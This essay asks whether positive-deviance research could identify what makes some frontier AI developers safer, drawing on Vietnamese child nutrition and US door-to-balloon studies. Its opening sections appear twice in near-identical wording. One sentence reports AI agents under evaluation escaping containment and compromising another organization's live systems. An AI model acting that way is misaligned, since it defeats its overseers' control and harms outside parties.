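# What Sets the Safest AI Organizations Apart: Can Studying Outliers Tell Us?

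## How positive deviance works and what it requires

Positive deviance is a research method for finding solutions among people or organizations that already do well. An investigator finds the few members of a group who get unusually good results under the same constraints as the rest, and works out what they do differently. The investigator then checks on a larger sample whether those practices are associated with better results, and helps the others adopt them. Nutritionists developed the method in poor communities where some children thrived while most were underfed, and health researchers later took it into hospitals and clinics. The method is appealing because what some members of a group manage to do, others with the same money and tools can probably do too.

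AI developers, the companies that train advanced general-purpose AI models, seem a natural group to study next because they do similar work under similar pressures. It would be useful to know whether any of them is markedly safer than its rivals, and why. Using positive deviance to find out requires meeting some fairly demanding conditions, which the hospital researchers spelled out.

### What "deviance" means here

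The name "positive deviance" is unfortunate, because deviance ordinarily means rule-breaking and safety researchers already use the word for something bad. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of "normalization of deviance" in her study of the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster to describe how an unsafe practice comes to look normal because nothing has gone wrong yet. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies that idea to AI companies, so its subject is drift toward failure, which is close to the opposite of positive deviance. *The Positive Deviance Approach* (Baxter and Lawton, 2022) uses "deviant" in a statistical sense, for an individual or group whose overall performance is far from the norm.

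Management scholars define positive deviance differently. *Toward the construct definition of positive deviance* (Spreitzer and Sonenshein, 2004) defines it as intentional behavior that departs from a group's norms "in honorable ways". The University of Michigan's summary of their work, *Understanding the Impact of Positive Deviance in Work Organizations*, adds that the honorable intention counts whatever the outcome. By that standard, an engineer who resigned in protest could qualify even if nothing became safer, and a company with an excellent record could fail to qualify because it had only done ordinary things well. Finding out which practices make organizations safer requires the statistical definition, so "outlier" below means an organization whose measured safety is unusually good for its group.

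### Origins in nutrition research

The idea of learning from people who do unusually well predates the positive deviance method. According to United Nations University's *The literature and its policy and programme implications*, Hegsted urged nutrition researchers in 1967 to study the reasons for success rather than failure. Wray argued in 1972 that mothers who kept their children adequately fed in terrible surroundings seemed to know more than the professionals. Wishik, also in the 1970s, proposed a procedure for applying the idea. Researchers would find families with a young child in the top quarter for height and weight, study how they obtain, store and prepare food, and build nutrition programs on what they do. He assumed that unusual practices of local origin would be affordable and acceptable to the neighbors. The most famous application came in Vietnamese villages in the 1990s.

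A study by Burma's Department of Medical Research illustrates both the promise of positive deviance and a trap. The accepted theory, based mostly on studies of malnourished children, was that infants fall behind when breast milk runs short after six months and their mothers are slow to add other food. Cho Nwe Oo and colleagues weighed what a subsample of 874 children ate and drank, including breast milk. During the first six months, the best-nourished infants got more breast milk and fewer calories from supplementary food than the others did.

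That finding may not be a sound basis for advice, because the good result may have produced the "practice". United Nations University raises the possibility that bigger babies suck harder and so stimulate more milk. Only 4 percent of the well-nourished children had been underweight at birth, against 17.5 percent of the average group and 36.7 percent of the malnourished. The same problem arises with organizations. Baxter and Lawton point out that high job satisfaction on an excellent hospital ward could be an effect of the excellence.

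### The four steps

Bradley, Curry and colleagues (2009), in *Research in action*, set out the version of the method that most suits organizations.

Bradley's group developed a four-step method for studying positive deviance while researching how quickly American hospitals treat heart attacks. Investigators first use performance data that the field already trusts to find organizations that are consistently at the top. They then study those organizations in depth through site visits, open-ended interviews and documents. They choose outliers that differ in size, ownership and location, and keep adding sites until new ones stop yielding new ideas. This work produces only hypotheses, so in the third step they make the hypotheses measurable and test them statistically on a large, representative sample. Last, they work with professional bodies and likely adopters to spread the practices that the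 tests support.

The third step, testing, does the most to separate causes from coincidences. A dozen excellent organizations may all hold a daily safety meeting, but the other organizations may hold one too. Even a good test has limits, since a survey taken at one moment can show a correlation but not the direction of cause. Some hypotheses also drop out because nobody can measure them well, and these tend to be about trust, leadership and culture. Baxter and Lawton conclude that interviews and observation may be enough for cultural factors. I would be wary of relying on them alone in any field where the interviewers know beforehand which organizations perform best.

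## How positive deviance works and what it requires

Positive deviance is a research method for finding solutions among people or organizations that already do well. An investigator finds the few members of a group who get unusually good results under the same constraints as the rest, and works out what they do differently. The investigator then checks on a larger sample whether those practices are associated with better results, and helps the others adopt them. Nutritionists developed the method in poor communities where some children thrived while many were malnourished, and health researchers later took it into hospitals and clinics. The method is appealing because others can probably match what a neighbor achieves with the same money and tools.

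AI developers, the companies that train advanced general-purpose AI models, seem like a natural group to study next. They do similar work under similar pressures, and it would be useful to know whether any of them is markedly safer than its rivals, and why. Positive deviance can answer that only under some fairly demanding conditions.

### What "deviance" means here

*The Positive Deviance Approach* (Baxter and Lawton, 2022) uses "deviance" in a statistical sense, for an individual or group whose overall performance is far from the norm. The name is unfortunate, because in ordinary speech deviance means rule-breaking, and safety researchers already use the word for something bad. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster and developed the idea of "normalization of deviance" to describe how an unsafe practice comes to look normal because nothing has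 gone wrong yet. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies that idea to AI companies, so it is about drift toward failure, which is close to the opposite of positive deviance.

Management scholars define positive deviance differently. *Toward the construct definition of positive deviance* (Spreitzer and Sonenshein, 2004) defines it as intentional behavior that departs from a group's norms "in honorable ways". The University of Michigan's summary of their work, *Understanding the Impact of Positive Deviance in Work Organizations*, adds that the honorable intention counts whatever the outcome. By that standard, an engineer who resigned in protest could be a positive deviant even if nothing became safer. A company with an excellent safety record could fail to qualify because it had only done ordinary things well. Learning which practices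 make organizations safer requires the statistical definition, so "outlier" below means an organization whose measured safety is unusually good for its group.

### Origins in nutrition research

The idea behind positive deviance predates the method. According to United Nations University's *The literature and its policy and programme implications*, Hegsted urged nutrition researchers in 1967 to study the reasons for success rather than failure. Wray argued in 1972 that mothers who kept their children adequately fed in terrible surroundings seemed to know more than the professionals did. Also in the 1970s, Wishik turned the idea into a procedure: find families with a young child in the top quarter for height and weight, study how they obtain, store and prepare food, and build nutrition programs on what they do. Wishik assumed that neighbors would find unusual practices of local origin feasible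 and acceptable. The most famous application was in Vietnamese villages in the 1990s.

A study by Burma's Department of Medical Research illustrates both the promise and a pitfall of positive deviance. The accepted theory, based mostly on studies of malnourished children, was that infants fall behind when breast milk runs short after six months and their mothers are slow to add other food. Cho Nwe Oo and colleagues weighed what a subsample of 874 children ate and drank, including breast milk. During the first six months, the best-nourished infants got more breast milk and fewer calories from supplementary food than the others.

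This finding may be a poor basis for advice, because the good result may have produced the "practice". United Nations University raises the possibility that bigger babies suck harder and so stimulate more milk. Only 4 percent of the well-nourished children had been underweight at birth, against 17.5 percent of the average group and 36.7 percent of the malnourished. The same problem arises with organizations. Baxter and Lawton point out that high job satisfaction in an excellent hospital team could be an effect of the team's excellence.

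### The four steps

Bradley, Curry and colleagues (2009) describe a version of the method for organizations in *Research in action*, using their own study of how quickly American hospitals treat heart attacks as the example.

Investigators start with performance data that the field already trusts and identify the organizations that consistently rank at the top. They study these organizations in depth through site visits, open-ended interviews and documents. They deliberately choose outliers that differ in size, ownership and location, and keep adding sites until new ones stop yielding new ideas. This work produces only hypotheses, so the investigators next define measures for them and test them statistically on a large, representative sample. Finally, they work with professional bodies and likely adopters to spread the practices that the tests support.

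The statistical test is the main way to separate real differences from coincidences. A dozen excellent organizations may all hold a daily safety meeting, but the other organizations may hold one too. Even a good test has limits, since a survey taken at one moment shows correlation but not the direction of causation. Some hypotheses are also dropped because nobody can measure them well, and these tend to be the ones about trust, leadership and culture. Baxter and Lawton suggest that qualitative evidence may be enough for cultural factors, but relying on it is risky when interviewers already know which organizations are the top performers.

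Most researchers stop before testing their hypotheses. *What methods are used to apply positive deviance within healthcare organisations?* (Baxter, Taylor and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 37 articles from 22 projects. Six articles reported some test of the hypotheses, and only Bradley's team had run one on a larger and more representative sample. Much of the work called positive deviance therefore completes only the first half of the method, producing plausible but untested ideas about why some organizations do well.

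In a community-led version, closer to the method's roots, members of the community do the investigating. This version also has four steps: define the problem, determine whether anyone is already doing better, discover what they do, and design ways for others to practice it. *Creating safe spaces to prevent unintentional childhood injuries among the Bedouins* contrasts this approach with "best practice" programs handed down by experts. The hope is that people will adopt a solution more readily if they found it themselves. *Improving Peer Relationships Through Positive Deviance Practices* recommends the approach for stubborn problems that are not purely technical and require a change in behavior.

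Investigators who follow the community-led version rarely test whether the practices they found are associated with better outcomes. This version also relies on neighbors who are willing to teach each other, which competing companies may be reluctant to do. Bradley and colleagues' version is the better standard for studying what makes some organizations safer.

### When the method works

Bradley and colleagues are clear that their approach does not suit every field. Their conditions come to five:

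1. The field has concrete performance measures that are valid and widely accepted, and investigators can get the data. There were no public data on falls among elderly hospital patients, for example, so a study of falls would have been difficult.
2. Performance varies a good deal, and the same organizations stay on top. One good year may be luck.
3. The top performers are willing to explain how they do it.
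4. There are enough organizations for a statistical test on a representative sample.
5. Other organizations care about the measure and want to do better on it.

They warn that positive deviance "is unlikely to produce meaningful results" where organizations are "highly proprietary" and regard their methods as trade secrets. They also concede that the method can only find what somebody is already doing, so if no organization in the field has solved the problem, studying the best of them will not produce the solution.

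The choice of measure matters more than anything that comes after it. *The use of positive deviance approach to improve health service delivery* (Kassie, Eakin and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 125 articles and concluded that every later result depends on having identified true outliers. Twelve of the articles relied on recommendations to choose the outliers, and six did not make their criteria clear. The statistical test offers less protection against a bad measure than one might expect, because investigators normally use the same measure to pick the outliers and to judge whether their practices work. If that measure rewards the wrong thing, the test will repeat the error, even with a large sample.

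### Choosing measures and comparators

Health researchers distinguish outcome measures, such as deaths and infections, from process measures, such as whether staff follow an established clinical standard. For an AI developer, the harm its models do in use would be an outcome, and letting outsiders test a model before release would be a process. People ultimately care about outcomes, but these can be rare, slow to appear, or affected by many things outside the organization's control. Process measures are often more sensitive to differences in quality. Baxter and Lawton give the example of a bowel cancer campaign, for which screening rates may be a more useful measure than the number of cancers. Screening rates are useful here because doctors already know that screening helps. Where nobody has established such a link, a high process score shows only that an organization follows the practice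 being measured.

Some measures mislead in less obvious ways. Baxter and Lawton discuss a staff survey that asks whether the employer acts to prevent reported errors from happening again. An employer that disciplined everyone who made a mistake could score well. A low count of reported incidents may mean that staff are afraid to report. A hospital might have very few injuries to psychiatric patients during physical restraint because it sedates its patients so heavily that staff seldom need to restrain them. To catch this, an investigator needs a balancing measure, here the use of antipsychotic drugs, to show whether the hospital got its good score by making something else worse.

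Investigators also need to study average or poor performers alongside the outliers, as comparators. Seven of the 22 projects that Baxter and colleagues reviewed looked only at outliers, so they could not show that the outliers did anything special. Investigators usually choose the worst performers as comparators, which makes differences easy to spot but may reveal only what separates competence from failure. Average performers are better for learning what makes the outliers excellent rather than just good.

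United Nations University's *Research considerations* describes a Mexican study in which comparing only the extremes obscured a pattern. Across all the children, those whose mothers actively fed them were taller for their age. The relationship looked much weaker when the researchers compared only the tallest third with the shortest third, because the mothers of the tallest children were less active than the mothers of those in the middle. Thriving children may need less coaxing to eat.

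Finally, the outliers must have succeeded under roughly the same constraints as everyone else. Baxter and Lawton imagine a ranking of maternity units in which local doctors and midwives explain that one of the top five is a specialist center with extra money and the best junior doctors. Its results are real, but an ordinary unit lacks the resources to copy them. Statistical adjustment for such differences helps, though the choice of adjustment can change which units rank highest. Comparisons of AI developers would need the same kind of adjustment, since a company whose models are weak or little used may cause little harm without being careful.

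### Learning from failure, from ordinary work and from the best

In most safety work, investigators collect incident reports, look for the cause of each accident and try to remove it. Safety researchers now call this approach Safety-I. Followers of a newer school, Safety-II, study everyday work because they think good and bad outcomes arise in the same way, from people constantly adjusting to changing conditions. Positive deviance differs from both in studying exceptionally good performance. Baxter and Lawton observe that its logic is still closer to Safety-I, because it assumes that exceptional results have causes that people can identify and spread. The method is attractive for a dangerous technology because nobody has to wait for a disaster. Barkett and colleagues admit that the full evidence for the drift they describe exists only after the failure it predicts. But when accidents are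 rare, a clean record is also weak evidence of safety, because a careless organization may have been lucky so far.

### AI developers and evaluators

The developers that matter most here build frontier models, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. The group is small. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish policies on how they assess and limit severe risks, and four joined later. By March 2025, twelve had published them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR is itself an AI evaluator, an outside organization that tests models or reviews developers' safety claims. There could also be outliers among evaluators, if some reliably catch problems that others miss.

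Studying the safest AI developers could help the others because they share many of the same difficulties. Barkett and colleagues describe commercial pressure to treat safety work as friction, a habit of reading each uneventful release as proof of safety, warnings that do not reach the people who decide, and safety rules that the developers write and enforce for themselves. If one company handles these problems better than its rivals, the others could learn from it. They have few other sources of guidance, since older industries built up their safety standards over decades, often after accidents, and AI has not had that time. AI accidents have already begun, however. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's own report on an incident in July 2026, in which AI agents under evaluation escaped containment and compromised another organization's live systems.

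Two of the five conditions look doubtful, because twenty companies are very few for a statistical test and developers keep a great deal secret. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. When a developer grants deeper access, it usually does so under a private contract and can influence the assessment's timing, its scope and what gets published.

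Searches of preprints and the wider web in December 2026 found no study that had applied the full method to AI developers or evaluators, but some researchers have done related work. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies to AI the research on accidents and on organizations that maintain strong safety with unreliable technology. It warns against treating safety culture as a component that can be installed. Barkett and colleagues propose tracking successive versions of developers' safety policies to see whether companies loosen them after moves by competitors or revise them in response to new safety information. Tracking each company separately would provide a process measure for comparing developers, though it would not show whose models do less harm.

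## Child nutrition in Vietnam

The best-known use of positive deviance began in December 1990, when Jerry and Monique Sternin arrived in Hanoi to open an office for the American charity Save the Children. Two thirds of Vietnamese children under five were malnourished. Earlier programs had handed out extra food, but the gains usually faded once the programs ended. In *Combating Malnutrition in the Land of a Thousand Rice Fields* (2009), Singhal, Sternin and Durá recount that a foreign ministry official refused to extend Jerry Sternin's visa unless he showed results within six months. The Sternins could not wait for cleaner water or higher incomes, so they turned to positive deviance, which the nutrition researcher Marian Zeitlin had been studying.

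### Finding the families

The Sternins started with four villages in Quang Xuong, a district south of Hanoi. Volunteers weighed about 2,000 children under three in three and a half days and found 64 percent of them malnourished. The Sternins then asked whether any of the well-nourished children came from very poor families. Some did, and villagers visited six of these families in each village.

The families were adding sweet potato greens and tiny shrimps and crabs from the rice paddies to their children's meals. These foods were free for anyone to gather, but most villagers thought them unsuitable for small children. The families also fed their children three or four times a day instead of the usual two, made sure they ate the food, and washed the children's hands before and after meals.

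Save the Children repeated the procedure in other districts. The most detailed results come from four communes with 26,057 inhabitants, where the program ran from 1993 to 1995. The Sternins and David Marsh describe them in a chapter of *Hearth Nutrition Model* (1997), edited by Wollinka, Keeley and colleagues. In these communes, the local team visited four very poor families with a well-nourished child and, for comparison, two wealthy families with a severely malnourished one. The team judged wealth by a public ranking of rice production. The comparison showed that money was neither necessary nor sufficient for a child to be well nourished.

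Six families are far too few to test an explanation, and the program went straight from finding the practices to teaching them. Zeitlin defends the small number in her preface to the field guide by Sternin, Sternin and Marsh (1998), *Designing a Community-Based Nutrition Program Using the Hearth Model*. She writes that six is about as many households as a village team can discuss properly. Under the guide's method, the team also checks its findings against the judgment of a panel of local experts.

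A study of Afghan refugees in Pakistan gives some idea of what such a small inquiry catches and misses. Lapping and colleagues compared one with a case-control study, which looks for statistical differences between well-nourished and malnourished children. According to the summary in *Sexual and reproductive health and maternal welfare among Afghan refugee women*, the inquiry found 12 uncommon behaviors, and the case-control study found six significant associations with good nutrition. Both methods identified feeding behaviors. The inquiry's home visits also revealed how actively and warmly mothers fed their children, which the case-control study missed, but only the case-control study confirmed that using health services helped.

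### Teaching by practice

Once the villagers in Quang Xuong knew what the successful families did, they considered teaching others through posters, talks and household visits. According to Singhal and colleagues, a skeptical elder objected that people learn far more from seeing than from hearing, and far more still from doing. The Sternins designed the program around that idea.

In the 1993–95 communes, a volunteer in each hamlet ran sessions on 12 days over two weeks, and repeated them every month for as long as the hamlet needed them. To attend, mothers had to bring a handful of shellfish or greens, so they had to gather the food daily. They took turns cooking an extra meal, which the children ate on the spot because the volunteer forbade anyone to take it home. The volunteer weighed each child at the start and end of the two weeks, and mothers could see the improvement. Because similar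 sessions elsewhere took place in volunteers' kitchens, this kind of program became known as Positive Deviance/Hearth.

The program also included much that was unrelated to the discovered practices. The commune's committee bought fat, rice, and eggs or tofu for the meals, and had the children dewormed every six months. Volunteers weighed every child under three every two months and sent the worst cases to a health center. If a child had not recovered after two rounds of sessions, the family could get ten laying hens on credit, but had to feed the child 20 of the roughly 90 eggs the hens laid each month. IIED's *The Positive Deviance approach to malnutrition* (2013) reports that the first pilot succeeded "without distributing food", but that description does not fit the communes that produced the most famous result.

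### The 74 percent

In November 1993, 23 percent of the under-threes in the four communes were severely malnourished, meaning that their weight was more than three standard deviations below the international median for their age. Two years later the figure was 6 percent. This is the 74 percent reduction that Marsh, Schroeder and colleagues (2004) cite in *The power of positive deviance* and that Baxter and Lawton repeat. (The unrounded counts, 434 of 1,893 children and 105 of 1,629, give 72 percent.)

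The figure comes from a before-and-after comparison with no control group. Most of the under-threes in the second count were born after the first, so the figure describes child nutrition across the communes rather than the recovery of particular children. The investigators also followed the original children, and severe malnutrition among them fell even further, to 4 percent.

When the same children are measured again, extreme scores tend to be followed by less extreme ones, an effect called regression to the mean. The severely malnourished children gained 1.44 standard deviations on average and the moderately malnourished gained 0.58, while those who started at a normal weight lost 0.44. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern, and it probably explains some of the recovery among the severely malnourished. It cannot explain all of the changes, because the average for all the children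 also rose, by 0.36 standard deviations.

Vietnam's rising prosperity is another possible explanation. Nationally, the share of under-fives who were underweight fell from 51.5 percent in 1990 to 13.8 percent in 2016, or about one and a half percentage points a year. Among the children the program followed, it fell by about 14 points in two years. The Sternins and Marsh add that communes that joined the program later had started with levels of malnutrition similar to those that joined earlier, which would be odd if conditions were improving quickly everywhere.

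Some outside evidence supports these results. In October 1995, Vietnam's National Institute of Nutrition found that severe malnutrition was 68 percent lower in a program area than in a demographically similar area nearby. This survey is important because the program's own volunteers had done the weighing for the other figures. However, a single survey cannot show that the two areas started out equally badly off. The program probably did a lot of good, but these data cannot show how much. Marsh and colleagues acknowledge that "relatively weak study designs" limited what they could attribute to the program.

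### The randomized evaluation

Save the Children therefore ran a stronger test, which Marsh and Pachon (2002) describe in *Design of a prospective, randomized evaluation of an integrated nutrition program*. Of 12 poor communes in Phu Tho province, west of Hanoi, six received a ten-month program and six did not. The researchers randomly selected 240 children aged 5 to 25 months, half from each group of communes, and collected data on them monthly for six months and again at 12 months. They dewormed the children in both groups, so deworming could not explain any difference between the groups.

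Dirk Schroeder and colleagues reported in *An integrated child nutrition intervention improved growth of younger, more malnourished children* (2002) that, across all 238 children studied, those in the program communes did not grow significantly better than the others. A benefit appeared only among children who were both younger and more malnourished at the start.

That subgroup is worth taking seriously because only malnourished children attended the sessions, and a random sample includes many children who didn't need them, which dilutes the average effect. The trial was also small, since children in the same commune share food supplies and health workers, and 12 communes provide less information than 240 unrelated children would. But subgroup findings are often flukes when the overall result is null, and the closest comparison does not support this one. An evaluation of a similar program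 in Haiti, also in the volume by Wollinka and colleagues, compared 192 participants with 185 children from other communities and found that the program benefited mildly malnourished children but not severely malnourished ones. The Haitian study was not randomized and had problems with how it selected children, so it does not refute the Vietnamese result, but it remains uncertain which children the program helps most.

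The evidence on behavior is more favorable. Marsh and colleagues report that children in the program communes ate and breastfed more often, ate larger portions, took in more energy and had fewer respiratory infections. The food intake results come from *Effect of an Integrated Child Nutrition Intervention on the Complementary Food Intake* (Pachón, Schroeder and colleagues, 2002) and rely on recall of what each child had eaten in the previous 24 hours. These reports may be biased, because mothers who have just taken a course on feeding know which answers sound good. The researchers also videotaped some meals at home.

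Later summaries have tended to leave out the awkward part. Marsh and colleagues say only that children in the program "grew better". A 2026 review, *Leveraging the Positive Deviance Approach to Drive Behavior Change in Noncommunicable Diseases*, presents the trial's findings, the original pilot and an 85 percent fall in malnutrition as if they all came from one study.

### Whether the practices lasted

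The strongest evidence for the program may come from children who never took part. For *Sustained positive deviant child care practices and their effects on child growth* (2002), Mackintosh, Marsh and their colleagues returned to the 1993–95 communes three and four years after Save the Children had left. They measured an older child and a younger sibling in each of 46 households that had been in the program and 25 in a neighboring community.

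The younger siblings in program households averaged 1.82 standard deviations below the median weight for their age, compared with 2.45 below in the comparison community. Their mothers reported giving them 2.9 main meals a day, compared with 2.2, and 96 percent offered snacks, compared with 52 percent. Height for age did not differ significantly. The siblings had never eaten a meal at a session, so the food supplied there cannot explain why they were heavier. Their mothers had apparently gone on doing what they had learned. However, all the comparison households came from one community, which may have differed in other ways.

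### Later programs

Charities have since taken Positive Deviance/Hearth to many countries. A 2011 systematic review by Bisits Bullen covered 17 programs in 12 countries. The Emergency Nutrition Network (ENN) describes its findings as mixed, both on whether the programs worked and on whether the gains lasted. Nine of the programs had only before-and-after measurements without a control group, and the 74 percent figure has the same weakness.

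A newer review and meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of Positive Deviance Approach to Reduce Malnutrition among under Five Children* (2023), is more positive. It concludes that community programs of this kind improve children's nutrition, and cites a program in Cambodia where underweight fell by 12.8 percent relative to a control group. Study designs have improved too. In *Evaluation of mobile phone-based Positive Deviance/Hearth child undernutrition program in Cambodia* (2021), researchers randomly assigned 24 health center areas to three groups, one of which received only standard care.

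Taken together, the later studies suggest that the model can work but does not reliably produce anything like the results of the 1990s.

### Separating the practices from the rest of the program

All these evaluations tested several interventions together. None of the Vietnam evaluations compared children who got the shrimps and greens with children who got the same attention, teaching and extra meals but no shrimps or greens. The Haiti evaluators proposed studies that would separate the effects of the parts, for example by giving some children deworming, some the meals, some both and some neither.

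The discovered practices may have mattered less as information than the story implies. In Haiti, the evaluators noted that mothers of well-nourished children described much the same diet in every community, and that the program's paid educators already knew this diet. They thought the inquiry was useful mainly for persuading other mothers that they could afford to feed their children better. Zeitlin makes a similar point in her preface to the guide by Sternin and colleagues. Her own five-country research had linked good nutrition to breastfeeding, varied diets, cleanliness and attentive parents. She calls these findings "numbingly obvious", and the effects were small. She adds that the program also rests on decades of experience in rehabilitating children and teaching their mothers.

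The shrimps are a better example of real discovery, because they were specific to the place and most villagers disapproved of feeding them to small children. Even so, the evidence supports the whole program more strongly than any one practice. Anyone who copies a single habit from a successful organization has much weaker evidence for it than the Vietnamese program's success might suggest.

### Why Vietnam suited the method

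Few problems fit positive deviance as well as child malnutrition in Vietnam. There were thousands of families to search, and they farmed the same land under much the same constraints. Weight for age is cheap to measure and hard to dispute, it changes within weeks, and it is closely tied to what people care about, whether children survive and grow. A visitor could see what the successful mothers did in the kitchen, and the mothers had no reason to hide it because they lost nothing if a neighbor's child ate shrimps too.

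The communes were also unusually well equipped to spread a practice, with an active women's union, high literacy and loudspeakers that reached every household. Most important, the food missing from children's diets was available in the paddies. In Bangladesh, by contrast, program staff struggled to find a nourishing menu that poor families could afford, according to Wollinka and colleagues. Conditions are also harder in parts of Vietnam. World Vision's *Climbing Higher* (2025) reports that 22.2 percent of under-fives were underweight in 2024 across 16 of its program areas, even though the charity had been using Positive Deviance/Hearth in some mountain districts since 2014.

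Marsh and colleagues say the method works best when between 1 and 10 percent of the group already has the successful behavior. If the behavior is rarer, finding examples takes too many resources, and if it is more common, people learn little new from it. Among the twenty companies that had signed up to publish AI safety policies, at most two would have the behavior.

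## Faster heart-attack treatment in American hospitals

Bradley's team built its version of positive deviance around a study of heart-attack treatment, which remains the fullest use of the method on organizations. In one severe type of heart attack, a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the heart muscle, which keeps dying until blood flows again. Doctors can reopen the artery by threading a thin tube into it and inflating a small balloon. Cardiologists call the time from arrival at the hospital to this treatment "door-to-balloon time", and American guidelines set a target of 90 minutes.

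In 2004 and 2005, fewer than half of patients were treated within the target time. That share had hardly changed for several years, even though other aspects of heart care were improving. Cardiologists had good reason to think that the delay led to more deaths. NEJM Clinician reported about 6 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients for every 15-minute reduction as treatment times fell from 150 minutes to under 90.

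Positive deviance suited this problem almost as well as it had suited child malnutrition in Vietnam. About 1,400 hospitals performed the procedure, a national registry already recorded how long they took, and a minority were meeting the target.

### Finding and testing the strategies

Bradley and colleagues found about 35 hospitals in the registry whose median time had been 90 minutes or less over their last 50 cases. They ranked these by how much they had improved in the previous four years and visited the most improved, where staff could explain what had changed. They stopped after 11 hospitals because they were hearing no new ideas. Picking the most improved hospitals risks regression to the mean, since some of them probably had bad luck four years earlier and good luck recently. That would have been a serious flaw if the study had ended with the visits.

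The researchers interviewed 122 people, including cardiologists, nurses, ambulance staff and administrators. Some hypotheses from the interviews concerned specific practices, such as letting emergency physicians call in the treatment team without waiting for a cardiologist. Others concerned the whole organization, such as support from senior managers, shared goals and physicians who took the lead.

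The visits could not show which of these practices saved time, because they included no slower hospitals for comparison and fast hospitals tend to do several sensible things at once. Across hundreds of hospitals, the combinations vary. Some summon the team with a single phone call but wait until the patient arrives, while others call before the patient arrives but need more than one call. A regression uses this variation to estimate the difference in treatment time associated with each practice when the other practices are held at their average.

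Bradley's team therefore surveyed 365 randomly selected hospitals and matched the answers to data on each hospital's door-to-balloon times. Five strategies were statistically significantly associated with faster treatment. The table also gives figures from American Medical News (2010) on how many hospitals in the later national campaign used each strategy when they joined (in late 2006 or the first half of 2007) and in the first half of 2008.

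| Strategy | Minutes saved | Use on joining | Use in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency physicians call in the team, instead of cardiologists | 8 | 52.1% | 59.7% |
| A single call summons the whole team | 14 | 30.6% | 37.3% |
| The hospital calls the team while the patient is still in the ambulance, based on a heart tracing taken there | 15 | 32.7% | 41.1% |
| The hospital expects the team within 20 to 30 minutes of the call | 16 | 81.2% | 88.7% |
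| Staff get prompt feedback on their times | 9 | 61.2% | 78.6% |

The savings add up to 62 minutes, but a hospital that adopted all five strategies would probably save less. For example, if the team is waiting when the patient arrives, summoning it faster saves no time.

These correlations come from a survey that one person at each hospital usually filled in, often the director of quality improvement. They are still more believable than most correlations of this kind, because four of the five strategies remove a delay that is part of the time being measured. For example, one phone call could be faster than several. The survey left out the hypotheses about leadership and shared goals, which were harder to measure.

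### The national campaign

In November 2006 the American College of Cardiology and 38 partner organizations launched the Door-to-Balloon Alliance to spread the strategies, with the goal of getting 75 percent of patients treated within 90 minutes. A hospital could enroll only if its chief executive committed to the goal. The Alliance offered a toolkit, online seminars, workshops and newsletters with success stories, and about 1,000 of the 1,400 eligible hospitals enrolled. In *Contemporary evidence*, a survey of 797 hospitals that had joined by June 2007, only 30.4 percent used at least four of the five strategies, and 9.3 percent used none.

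The campaign reached its goal. About half of patients got treatment in time in 2005, and more than 75 percent did by March 2008. By 2010, 91.4 percent did, according to Cardiovascular Business. The president of the American College of Cardiology gave the campaign much of the credit in the college's *Study Reflects Achievements of ACC's Door-to-Balloon Campaign* (2011).

*National efforts to improve door-to-balloon time* (Bradley et al., 2009) provides the best evidence on how much the campaign contributed. It compared enrolled hospitals with those that did not enroll, covering 831 hospitals in all. Patients at enrolled hospitals were more likely to get treatment in time, with an odds ratio of 1.16 (95 percent confidence interval 1.07 to 1.27). If 75 percent of patients at the other hospitals got treatment in time, that ratio implies about 78 percent at enrolled hospitals. This difference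 of three percentage points is small compared with the national rise of 25 points.

The comparison could understate or overstate the campaign's effect. The Alliance opened its materials and events to every hospital, so those that never enrolled may have benefited too. But hospitals that volunteer for a campaign are probably keener to improve in the first place. It is also hard to credit the five strategies with most of the improvement, because the changes in the table are modest. During the campaign's first year or so, use of each strategy rose by no more than 18 percentage points, and for four of them it rose by less than 9.

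Hospitals had other reasons to speed up. Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, was starting to publish how often each hospital met the target, and it paid modest bonuses for good results. Physicians could also count work on the campaign toward renewing their professional certification. Timely treatment also increased in South Korea, which had public reporting but was not part of the American campaign. *Public Reporting on the Quality of Care* puts the increase there at 14 percent between 2007 and 2012, with the rate above 90 percent from 2009 onward. Harlan Krumholz of Yale, who also worked on Bradley's study, led the researchers who documented the American rise to 91.4 percent. They concluded that no single activity explained the rise.

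Positive deviance probably helped by giving hospitals a short list of things to try when they were under pressure to treat patients faster. But the campaign's evaluation supports only a small effect of enrollment, and nobody can say how much slower hospitals would have been without the original study.

### Whether deaths fell

In September 2013, Daniel Menees and colleagues published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that cast doubt on the value of the effort to treat patients faster. They analyzed 96,738 admissions at 515 hospitals between July 2005 and June 2009. CardioExchange's *Too Much Emphasis on Door-to-Balloon Time?* (2013) reports that the median door-to-balloon time fell from 83 to 67 minutes, and the share of patients treated within 90 minutes rose from 59.7 to 83.1 percent. The share who died in the hospital barely changed, from 4.8 to 4.7 percent, or from 5.0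 to 4.7 percent after adjustment for differences between patients. Neither change in the death rate was statistically significant.

This result is only weak evidence that faster treatment doesn't save lives. If every 15 minutes saved prevents 6 deaths per 1,000 patients, saving 16 minutes should have lowered the death rate by about 0.6 percentage points. The adjusted rate fell by 0.3 points, and the margin of error, calculated roughly from the number of patients, is probably at least 0.4 points either way. The study therefore could not rule out either a benefit of the expected size or no benefit at all.

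An earlier study, *The dissociation between door-to-balloon time improvement and improvements in other...* (Wang, Fonarow and colleagues, 2009), compared 101 hospitals between 2005 and 2007. If faster treatment saved many lives, deaths should have fallen most at the hospitals that sped up most, but the study found almost no correlation between changes in speed and changes in death rates (r = 0.06). The hospitals that became faster did not improve more on other measures of heart-attack care either. However, the death rates covered all heart-attack patients, including many who never had the balloon procedure, which would dilute any benefit from faster treatment.

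Menees and his coauthor Hitinder Gurm offered an explanation in *Should We Be Looking Beyond Door-to-Balloon Time?*, an interview with Nallamothu (2013). Heart muscle begins to die soon after the artery closes, and most of what doctors can save is lost after two or three hours. Patients often spend much of that time at home or in an ambulance, but door-to-balloon time starts only when they reach the hospital. Menees and Gurm therefore thought the campaign had fixed the smaller, easier part of the delay.

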